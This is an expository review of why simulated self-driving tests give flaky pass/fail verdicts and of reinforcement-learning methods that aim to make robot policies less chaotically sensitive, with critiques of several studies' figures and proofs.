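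The physics engine moves objects forward in time steps. Many games set the length of each step to the time the previous frame took, so the simulated physics changes slightly when the computer is busy. Driving tests normally use a fixed step. The rendering engine, which produces the camera images, can also fall behind the physics.

Chance and colleagues measured how much these effects matter in CARLA with a fixed time step. They sent cars and pedestrians along set routes through a T-junction and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times. When two cars didn't collide, their positions varied by up to 3 centimetres between runs. When a car hit a pedestrian, positions varied by up to 59 centimetres, mostly after the impact. When the researchers kept the computer at no more than 75% load and excluded data from after collisions, the variation stayed below 1 centimetre in all six tests.

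Large deviations can also be rare. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than 10 centimetres, so an engineer who stopped after 100 runs could easily have missed all three.

The driving system can also add randomness. Apollo, an open-source autopilot, has a multithreading option that makes its behaviour depend on how quickly its modules run, and CARLA's built-in autopilot chooses some of its settings at random. TransFuser++ is an unlikely source, since its parameters are frozen and its randomness can be controlled. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first few observations, which Osikowicz and colleagues attribute to how the simulator sets up the scenario. Fixing the set-up could therefore make many of these tests repeatable.

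### From a small difference to a different verdict

When a repeated driving test gives a different result, it is usually because the simulator introduces a difference between runs, the closed loop amplifies it, and the vehicle is close enough to a safety limit for the amplified difference to change the result.

The simulator itself may introduce differences of only a few millimetres or centimetres between runs. A difference of 1 millimetre has to double about ten times to reach a metre. In traffic, small differences have many chances to grow because each driver reacts to the others. In one motorway scenario from the 2026 study, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated past the test car and cut in, causing a severe crash. In other runs, the neighbouring car was still slightly behind when it changed lanes, and the test car recovered from a milder collision. The first large difference between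 these runs was in the neighbouring car's path, not the test car's.

The safety limit then turns a continuous quantity into a pass or a fail. Suppose the smallest gap between two cars follows a bell curve across runs, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the average gap is 50 centimetres, the cars collide in fewer than one run in a million. If the average is 10 centimetres, they collide in about 16% of runs. The simulator and the driving system are equally variable in both cases, but only the second test is noticeably flaky.

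Amini and colleagues' results suggest that whether a repeated test changes its verdict depends on the driving system as well as the simulator. They gave Pylot and Transfuser consistent sets of tests in CARLA. The lane-keeping verdict changed in about 1% of Pylot's tests and 40% of Transfuser's. For keeping a safe distance from other cars, the rates were similar, at 6% and 4%. Transfuser's closed loop may amplify differences in steering, or Transfuser may drive closer to the lane-keeping limit. The limits also came from each system's earlier test set-up, which could explain part of the gap.

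Engineers could measure the three contributions separately. Replaying a fixed list of steering and braking commands would show how much the simulator itself varies. Running the complete system in a repeatable simulator, from starting positions a millimetre apart, would show how fast the closed loop amplifies that difference. Recording the smallest gap instead of a pass or fail would show how close the test comes to the limit.

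A faulty measurement can also change a test's result. In the flakiest scenario of the 2025 study, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier. The car did the same thing every time, but CARLA's collision sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

### Verdicts with the randomness switched off

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues removed the randomness and varied the scenario instead. They tested four open autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They made the results repeatable by disabling Apollo's multithreading, forcing Autoware to run its modules in a set order, and fixing the random settings of the other two.

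In one type of test, Apollo has to join a main road while another car approaches on it, with a third car further ahead. In one case, Apollo starts from a standstill and the car ahead is 90 metres beyond the merging point. Apollo waits safely if the approaching car starts 85 metres away, and merges safely if it starts 95 metres away. If the approaching car starts 90 metres away, Apollo hesitates, pulls out just as that car reaches the merging point, and hits the side of that car. At the road's speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour, a car covers the 5 metres between one starting position and the next in less than a quarter of a second.

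Any sensible driver waits when the approaching car is close and goes when it is far away, so at some distance the driver has to switch from waiting to going. Li and colleagues calculate that 59.5 metres would have been enough for Apollo to merge safely, so at 90 metres it could safely have either waited or gone immediately. It crashed because it started late instead of doing either.

The outcomes are stranger when only the starting position of the car ahead changes. The table gives three rows of Apollo's results, and within each row the approaching car always starts at the same distance.

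| Manoeuvre | Distance of approaching car | Outcome at increasing distances of the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Merging from a standstill | 90 m | waits at 0 m; merges at 5 to 30 m; waits at 35 to 85 m; crashes from 90 m |
| Merging at 15 m/s | 80 m | waits at 0 and 5 m; merges at 10 to 60 m; waits at 65 m; merges at 70 and 80 m; waits at 85 m; merges from 90 m |
| Changing lanes at 10 m/s | 60 m | waits at 0 to 35 m; the approaching car hits it at 40 to 55 m; changes lanes safely at 60 to 70 m; the approaching car hits it from 75 m |

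More free road ahead should never make a safe merge unsafe, so Li and colleagues expect a rational autopilot that proceeds with a certain amount of room to also proceed with more. Apollo breaks this rule in all three rows, though every outcome in the second row is safe. In the lane-change row, an engineer who tested only at 65 metres would see a safe manoeuvre and miss the crashes at shorter and longer distances.

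These verdicts are sensitive to the scenario, but they aren't flaky, because each one is repeatable. They also don't establish chaos, because the shifts are mostly 5 metres or more, far larger than a sensor error, and a single badly timed decision could produce each reversal without any exponential growth. Apollo's software failed in many of the other lane-change tests, which suggests ordinary programming faults. Still, any test that starts near one of these pass/fail boundaries could become flaky once the randomness is switched back on.

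### What reruns can find

If a scenario fails 10% of the time, the chance that five runs all pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An engineer who runs it five times will therefore probably conclude that it is safe.

| Failure rate per run | Chance that 5 runs all pass | Chance that 10 runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
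| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

All the studies in the first table used ten runs, so they will have missed many scenarios that rarely fail. But more runs take much longer. Each of the 128 CARLA scenarios from 2025 takes about five minutes, so on one machine ten runs of each take about 107 hours, 29 runs take 309 hours, and 299 runs take more than four months.

Some ways of handling reruns make the problem worse. If a developer repeats a failed test and accepts the software once it passes, a scenario that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts. Requiring every scenario to pass in the same run isn't practical either. If each of the 128 scenarios failed only 1% of the time, all of them would pass together in just 28% of runs, even with no change to the software.

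Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. They then recommend running every test several times and comparing the results statistically. This matters when an engineer compares a policy before and after retraining. Cowling's robot-arm tests showed that with only ten runs of each version, chance could explain all but a large difference.

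If a scenario fails in 10% of reruns because of thread timing, a real car wouldn't necessarily crash in 10% of such encounters, because real traffic varies in other ways. A more informative test would make the simulator repeatable, then vary the starting positions and reaction times by realistic amounts, recording the random seed so that engineers can replay any failure.

Predicting which tests are flaky can avoid some reruns. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to do this from a single run. On three set-ups, the classifiers achieved F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 82% to 96%. They predict whether a test's measurements will vary noticeably, but not whether its pass-or-fail result will change.

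### Several simulators and shorter tests

A test can also pass in one simulator and fail in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows a lane-keeping system on a 70-metre road with three bends. The system stays in its lane in one simulator and leaves it in two others.

The MultiSim method searches for roads on which the driving system fails in more than one simulator. On average, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in the other simulators, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An earlier method, which searched two simulators separately and merged the results, reached 65%.

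This helps to filter out faults that belong to one simulator, but it can also filter out scenarios where tiny differences decide the outcome. If a car clears an obstacle by 2 centimetres, slightly different tyre physics will make it pass the test in one simulator and fail in another. MultiSim gives such a scenario low priority, although a real car might well crash in it. For safety testing, disagreement between simulators is a reason to check how close the car came to hitting the obstacle.

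Delta debugging is a standard technique for finding the cause of a failure. It repeatedly removes parts of a failing test and keeps each shorter version that still fails. One run isn't enough to tell whether a shorter version of a flaky test still fails, so Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, run each version repeatedly. They first group the failures by type, since one test can fail in several ways, and then accept a shorter test only if it reproduces the chosen type often enough and with similar measurements.

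For example, suppose a small rover follows a line through 20 waypoints and leaves its course at the 17th. The method discards the later waypoints and restarts the rover halfway along, at the 9th. If the rover still fails, the method restarts it at the 13th, and might end with a test that covers only waypoints 14 to 17.

Valle and colleagues tried shortening failing tests for a lift-dispatching program, a rover and a robot arm, but not for a car. The shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. This is expected in a sensitive closed loop, because a run that starts closer to the failure gives small differences less time to grow. The shorter test is therefore better for finding the fault but worse for estimating risk, since the failure occurs more often than in the full scenario.

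### How much of this concerns reinforcement learning

Most of these results come from systems that weren't trained with reinforcement learning. TransFuser++ learned by imitation, and Apollo follows explicit rules for how hard it may brake and accelerate. The sensitivity of test verdicts is therefore a problem for automated driving in general, and replacing reinforcement learning with another method wouldn't remove it.

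The MetaDrive driver did learn by reinforcement, and it had the lowest flaky rates. This is weak evidence that its policy is robust, because only 71 of 1,500 MetaDrive scenarios showed any difference between runs, so in most of them the policy had no difference to amplify. In one of the three flaky scenarios, the car stayed in the middle lane in some runs and finished without a violation, while in others it moved to the right-hand lane and hit the pavement several times. Starting the same driver from slightly displaced positions in all 1,000 scenarios would test its sensitivity properly.

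A reinforcement-learning policy can also control the traffic around the driving system being tested, as in the work of Distelzweig and colleagues. If that traffic is sensitive to small changes, it can make the test flaky even when the driving system itself is not sensitive.

In production cars, the effect of a policy's sensitivity depends on which part of the system was trained with reinforcement learning. If the policy steers the car directly, small differences in conditions can change how the car drives, unless a safety filter prevents it. If reinforcement learning trained only the simulated traffic, the sensitivity affects the quality of the tests but not how the car drives on the road. Public crash statistics can't separate these cases, because they cover the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and any conventional software that overrides the learned parts.

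### Safety records on the road

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the largest record. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and adds that the advantage was greater for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

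An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo robotaxis had fewer reported crashes than human drivers, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, which complicates the comparison.

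Waymo's cars have had a low rate of injuries in the conditions where they drove, but this is evidence about chaotic policies only if Waymo's closed loop is chaotic.

Investigators can't tell from a crash total whether chaotic sensitivity contributed to a particular crash. They would have to restart the car's software in simulation from its recorded state several seconds before the crash, and repeat the run with changes smaller than the sensors' errors. If the car crashed in some runs but not others, they would then have to check whether the differences had grown exponentially or had only changed one close decision.

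## Can sensitivity be trained out, and at what cost?

A policy can sometimes remove chaos with very small corrections. Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained policies to control the logistic map with a multiplier of 3.8, which each action could change by at most 0.1. Without control, the map is chaotic, and small deviations from its balance point at about 0.737 grow 1.8-fold per step. Near that point, an action can shift the next state by about 0.019, enough to cancel a deviation of up to about 0.011. A policy can therefore wait until the state comes that close, as it eventually does on a chaotic path, and then hold it there.

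A walking robot has to keep moving, so holding it at one point doesn't help. Some methods instead try to make nearby motions converge, or at least separate more slowly. Others reduce the differences between training runs or between successive updates, rather than between the motions of the running machine.

### Penalising the spread of imagined futures

The learned model in which Dreamer V3 trains its policy is random, so it predicts a slightly different future each time, even from the same start. Young and Pugeault used this in 2024 to build a penalty on divergence, which they call Maximal Lyapunov Exponent regularisation. Their version imagines three futures from each start, each 15 steps long, and adds this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

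penalty = sum over the 15 steps of [variance of the predicted states + variance of the model's internal states]

The policy then does better if it chooses actions that keep the three futures close together.

The penalty made Pointmass stable, with λ falling from 0.0326 to −0.0275, but λ stayed positive on the other six tasks. λ fell most on Walker Stand, from 0.169 to 0.065. For an initial error of 0.0001, that drop extends the prediction horizon from about 55 steps (1.4 seconds) to about 141 (3.5 seconds). The horizon grew only from 57 steps to 66 on Walker Walk, and λ rose on Cartpole Swingup.

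The average return rose on four tasks and fell on three. The largest loss was on Cheetah Run, from 738 to 675, and the largest gain was on Cartpole Swingup, from 781 to 866. With three seeds per task, chance could explain changes of this size.

The short forecast may be one reason for the modest effect on λ. With λ at 0.16 per step, a gap grows only about 11-fold in 15 steps. The penalty also measures the spread from the model's own randomness, which is an imperfect stand-in for the growth of a small error. A policy could reduce the penalty just by staying in states that the model predicts confidently. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the method may work less well where the model is poor.

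Young says the penalty offers a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability. The 2024 results compare only the ordinary and penalised versions, so they don't show how much a stronger penalty would reduce return.

### Teaching a policy to repeat its best run

GIFT, the fine-tuning method that Young and Pugeault introduced in 2026, works on a policy that has already learned its task:

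1. Train the policy in the ordinary way.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states, and keep the run with the highest return as a reference.
3. Continue training with a new reward for following the reference. The original task reward plays no further part.

At each step, GIFT finds the point in the reference closest to the robot's current observation. The target is the observation that came next in the reference. If the robot ends up a distance d from that target, it earns

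reward = 1 / (1 + κ²d²), where κ² = 17/3

The reward is about 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. Because d includes every observed dimension, the policy now gets more reward for correcting an arm or ankle that the task reward did not account for.

A robot that falls behind the reference loses no reward for being late, because its target is always the next point on the reference from its current position. Two robots could both earn the full reward while staying half a stride apart, so even perfect training would leave the exponent λ at about zero. This may be why every exponent in the results is still slightly positive.

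| Task | λ, SAC | λ, SAC after GIFT | λ, PPO | λ, PPO after GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

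Fine-tuning makes SAC much less sensitive. On Humanoid Walk, an error of 0.0001 grew to 1 in about 48 steps before fine-tuning. Afterward, it grows only about 30-fold in 1,000 steps, to 0.003, so an observer could forecast the whole run. The largest reported drop in SAC's returns was on Walker Run, from 759 to 735, which is within the margin of error.

Young and Pugeault write that GIFT cut λ by roughly a factor of ten for both algorithms, but in their own figures the largest reduction for PPO was about threefold. On Walker Walk, λ rose slightly, though within the margin of error, and the return fell from 961 to 904.

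Fine-tuning the PPO humanoids lowered λ on all three tasks, but the return fell from 83.5 to 13.3 on Humanoid Stand and from 27.6 to 3.7 on Humanoid Walk. These policies had largely failed their tasks before fine-tuning, so the best of 128 failed runs was a poor example to copy.

Training out sensitivity would likely make a successful policy less adaptable. Young and Pugeault warn that a robot may not converge to the reference motion if it starts from a state unlike those they used to record it, or if the reference passes through states that are hard to control. A robot that has to turn, climb stairs or carry a load would probably need a reference for each situation, because the new reward penalises even useful departures from the recorded motion.

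### Training for convergence

GIFT encourages convergence but does not guarantee it. *Contraction theory* may provide a guarantee. A closed loop is contracting if the gap between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially, in which case λ is negative.

Ordinary distance is often a poor way to measure the gap. Two robots in the same place but moving at different speeds first move apart, even if their policy will soon bring them together. Contraction methods therefore weight positions and velocities with a matrix M(x), the contraction metric, which can vary with the state x. For a gap e, they define

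V = eᵀ M(x) e

and require V to fall at a rate of at least αV, where α is a chosen positive number.

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a four-legged robot together with a second network that outputs M(x). Training adds a penalty wherever the condition fails. The second network uses exact positions and velocities from the simulator, but the robot doesn't need that network after training.

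The method is meant to certify that trajectories converge and that a limited disturbance causes a limited deviation. This requires smooth physics, which a robot doesn't have when its foot hits the ground, and known limits on how steeply the policy and the metric change. Zinage and colleagues also assume that the robot stays in the region of states explored during training, although for a robot that might fall, this is much of what a safety proof would have to show.

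The proof also contains a sign error. Its main theorem adds up limits on the effects of the physics, the policy and the metric, subtracts α, and concludes that trajectories converge if the result is negative. A larger α demands faster convergence, so it should make the condition harder to meet, but subtracting it makes the condition easier to meet. Take an uncontrolled machine whose deviation x grows at the rate dx/dt = x, with M = 1. The limits add up to 2, so choosing α = 3 gives −1, and the theorem certifies convergence even though the deviation grows. The proof's definitions require adding α, which gives 5. With that correction the total can never be negative, so the theorem can't certify any policy. Training still applies a penalty at sampled states, but like Nasir and Zenati's sampled maximum, this provides evidence rather than proof.

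The experimental results are stronger. A real Unitree Go1 robot had to do a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The robot stayed inside the circle under ContractionPPO but drifted out under ordinary PPO and two other learned controllers, RMA and TumblerNet, although all had trained with the same rewards. ContractionPPO also held the handstand in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which were not part of its training.

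Zinage and colleagues also report failure rates over 2,500 episodes per method, probably in simulation given the number. Their table gives 0% for ContractionPPO, 20% for RMA, 99% for PPO and 100% for TumblerNet. Their text gives 10%, 38%, 89% and 100% respectively, and they don't explain the difference. Both sets of figures rank the methods in the same order. A version that used ordinary distance instead of the learned metric failed every time.

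A handstand suits this approach because the robot should always return to the same posture in the same place. Requiring contraction is too strict for some other tasks. For example, if a robot can pass a pillar on either side, its possible paths have to separate, so the closed loop can't be contracting everywhere. Convergence also doesn't guarantee safety, as the warehouse robot that always hit the pallet shows.

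Other researchers use contraction differently. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) proves that trajectories converge under the optimal policy if the discount factor is below a certain threshold, but training rarely finds the exact optimum. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) builds the contraction condition into a filter that makes the smallest correction to the policy's command that preserves stability.

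Training sometimes produces convergence without any of these additions. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) disturbed the internal memory of trained policies in mazes and video games, and the memory returned to the same repeating cycle. However, the disturbance did not directly change the state of the game, so the experiment tested only part of the closed loop.

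### Making separate training runs agree

None of these methods makes two training runs produce the same behaviour. GIFT takes a separate reference from each policy, so training with three seeds could produce three different gaits, each highly predictable. Using the same reference for every seed might reduce both problems, but Young and Pugeault did not test this.

Fixing the training seed is the simplest remedy for run-to-run divergence. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies, while five with different seeds had returns that varied by about 7% of the mean. But a fixed seed helps only if nothing else changes. If an engineer adjusts the reward, the policy gathers different experience, and training with the same seed can produce a different policy.

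*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) aims for a stricter property, that two runs with the same seed but newly gathered experience will, with high probability, produce exactly the same policy. Hussing and colleagues note that such guarantees mostly cover lookup tables and linear models, not neural networks. Their own method, QED, requires only that the policies be similar.

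QED makes a policy more random in states where estimates of the action values disagree. Suppose two runs have values Q₁ and Q₂ in a state s, and each chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Both use the temperature

α(s) = max(α_min, D(s)/κ)

where D(s) is the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂ for any action, κ is the permitted disagreement between the policies, and α_min is a small positive floor. Hussing and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two policies is then at most 2κ.

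The proof is short. For any action, the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is

(Q₁ − Q₂)/α + ln(Z₂/Z₁)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The first term is at most κ because α is at least D/κ. Each part of Z₂ is at most e^κ times the matching part of Z₁, so the second term is also at most κ. The KL divergence is an average of this logarithm, so it can't exceed 2κ.

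Suppose one run values the left and right routes round an obstacle at 10.0 and 10.3, and another run has these values swapped. At a temperature of 0.03, the runs almost always choose opposite routes, and the divergence is about 10. With κ = 0.5, the theorem gives a temperature of 0.6. The first run then goes right 62% of the time and the second 38%, and the divergence is 0.12, well below the limit of 1.

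In practice, a run has no access to another run's values, so QED trains two value networks within the same run and uses their disagreement instead. Because both networks learn from the same experience, they could agree with each other and still differ from another run's networks, although Hussing and colleagues found that the two kinds of disagreement were correlated early in training. The theorem also assumes a finite number of actions, while the robots in their experiments have continuous ones, so the evidence for QED in robotics is experimental.

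A well-chosen setting cut run-to-run divergence on the 18 tasks a hundredfold with no loss of return. The strictest setting reduced the return by about 5% with MAD-SAC, a version of SAC that also learns from model-generated experience, and by more than 10% with SAC. The variation in returns fell by up to half with MAD-SAC but not with SAC, where some runs failed to learn. Learning was also slower, and the policies still differed considerably on tasks with many joints.

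Making every policy more random with a fixed temperature works less well than QED. At the lowest divergence that Hussing and colleagues measured, its average return was about 7% lower. A small experiment shows one reason. The reward had two peaks, and the stored experience covered only one of them. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy found that peak. At 0.15, it sampled a wider range of actions, relied on false value estimates for actions it had no data on, and lost the peak.

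QED also reduces variety between runs. The Cheetah Run policies that had started with a hop, a walk or a jump all started with the same wide jump under QED. This consistency makes it easier to tell whether a change to the reward had the intended effect. But if the shared behaviour has a weakness, every run will probably have it, and a manufacturer can no longer train several policies and pick one without it. Hussing and colleagues ask when designers should preserve diversity between runs.

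### Steering training by the distribution of returns

Rahn and colleagues found that a single update can sometimes ruin a good policy. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to make such updates rarer. They replaced PPO's estimate of the average return with an estimate of the whole distribution of returns, then penalised distributions with heavy tails (frequent extreme results), as measured by a statistic called kurtosis.

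The method was tested by applying many alternative updates to trained policies and measuring the standard deviation of the resulting returns. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Task | PPO | Distribution only | Distribution with kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 94 | 77 |
| Hopper | 234 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 1,246 | 196 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 313 | 413 |

The penalty cut the spread by about three-quarters on Hopper and Walker2D, at similar average returns, but widened it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when PPO's value estimates correlate poorly with the actual returns. That correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and only 0.20 on Walker2D, which is consistent with their explanation, but the evidence comes from only four tasks.

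It isn't clear how the penalty works. In the published formula it depends only on the state, so it lowers the score of every action in that state equally and, on average, doesn't favour one action over another. The way PPO limits the size of its updates could still let the penalty have an effect, but the paper doesn't examine this.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues give a theoretical reason to learn the whole distribution in chaotic systems. They prove that this distribution changes smoothly with the starting state if small changes in the state cause only small changes in the distribution of next states. The assumption can hold when there is noise but fails in a deterministic chaotic system with exact observations, such as the simulated robots in Young and Pugeault's experiments.

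They tested the idea with QRDQN, a version of deep Q-learning that estimates the whole distribution of returns. It was little better than ordinary deep Q-learning on the logistic map and a similar system, but had a clearer advantage on two tasks in which a swimmer crosses a chaotic current. PPO achieved the highest return on three of the four tasks and learned about five times faster. These methods make learning steadier, but neither paper shows that the closed loop is less chaotic once the policy is trained.

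### When instability is useful

A robot lying on the floor is very predictable, so a strong enough penalty on divergence could discourage it from standing up. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a high reward in unstable states, such as standing upright, where small differences would grow quickly if the policy stopped correcting them.

With this reward alone, simulated pendulums and a humanoid-like figure swung up and balanced, reaching at least 98% of their full height. The researchers then added a reward for forward speed. With both rewards, the Walker ran upright with its torso at 1.19 metres, whereas with the speed reward alone it scooted along with its torso at 0.46 metres. The policy trained on both rewards scored 0.60 on the standard task reward, compared with 0.10 for speed alone and 0.78 for a policy trained on the standard reward.

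This may contradict Young and Pugeault less directly than it seems to. Shah and colleagues reward instability under actions fixed in advance, while λ measures the instability that remains after the policy's corrections. A robot that balances well could score high on the first measure and low on the second. The danger is greater early in training, before the robot can balance. GIFT avoids it by teaching the task first and stabilising afterwards. Dreamer V3's penalty applied throughout training, yet the return on Walker Stand fell only from 973 to 962, so the robot evidently still stood.

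Rewarding instability also has problems. The pendulums could earn reward by spinning freely and the Hopper by thrashing, until the researchers added friction to the joints. They ran all the tests in simulation. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) aims for more stable and less random exploration, and also rejects predictable motion as the goal of training.

### Did any method reduce failures?

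The methods reduce different kinds of sensitivity, and only one of the papers reports a failure rate.

| Method | What it makes more alike | Main cost or risk | Failure rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov regularisation | runs from nearby states | uneven effect; return fell on some tasks | no |
| GIFT | runs from nearby states | less freedom to depart from one recorded run | no, one simulated fall shown |
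| ContractionPPO | runs from nearby states | unsuitable where paths need to separate | yes |
| QED | policies from different seeds | less variety, slower learning | no |
| Kurtosis penalty | returns after alternative updates | wider spread on HalfCheetah | no |

ContractionPPO therefore has the best evidence of a safety benefit, since a robot that leaves the circle or falls off the platform has left a safe set. But Zinage and colleagues did not report λ, so it is unclear how much of the result convergence explains. They also limited how sharply the policy's commands could change with its observations, and that alone might help a robot keep its balance.

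The missing evidence for GIFT would be easy to collect. Young and Pugeault ran each policy from 100 starting states to measure its return. Counting the falls in runs like these would show whether the humanoids with lower exponents also fell less often.
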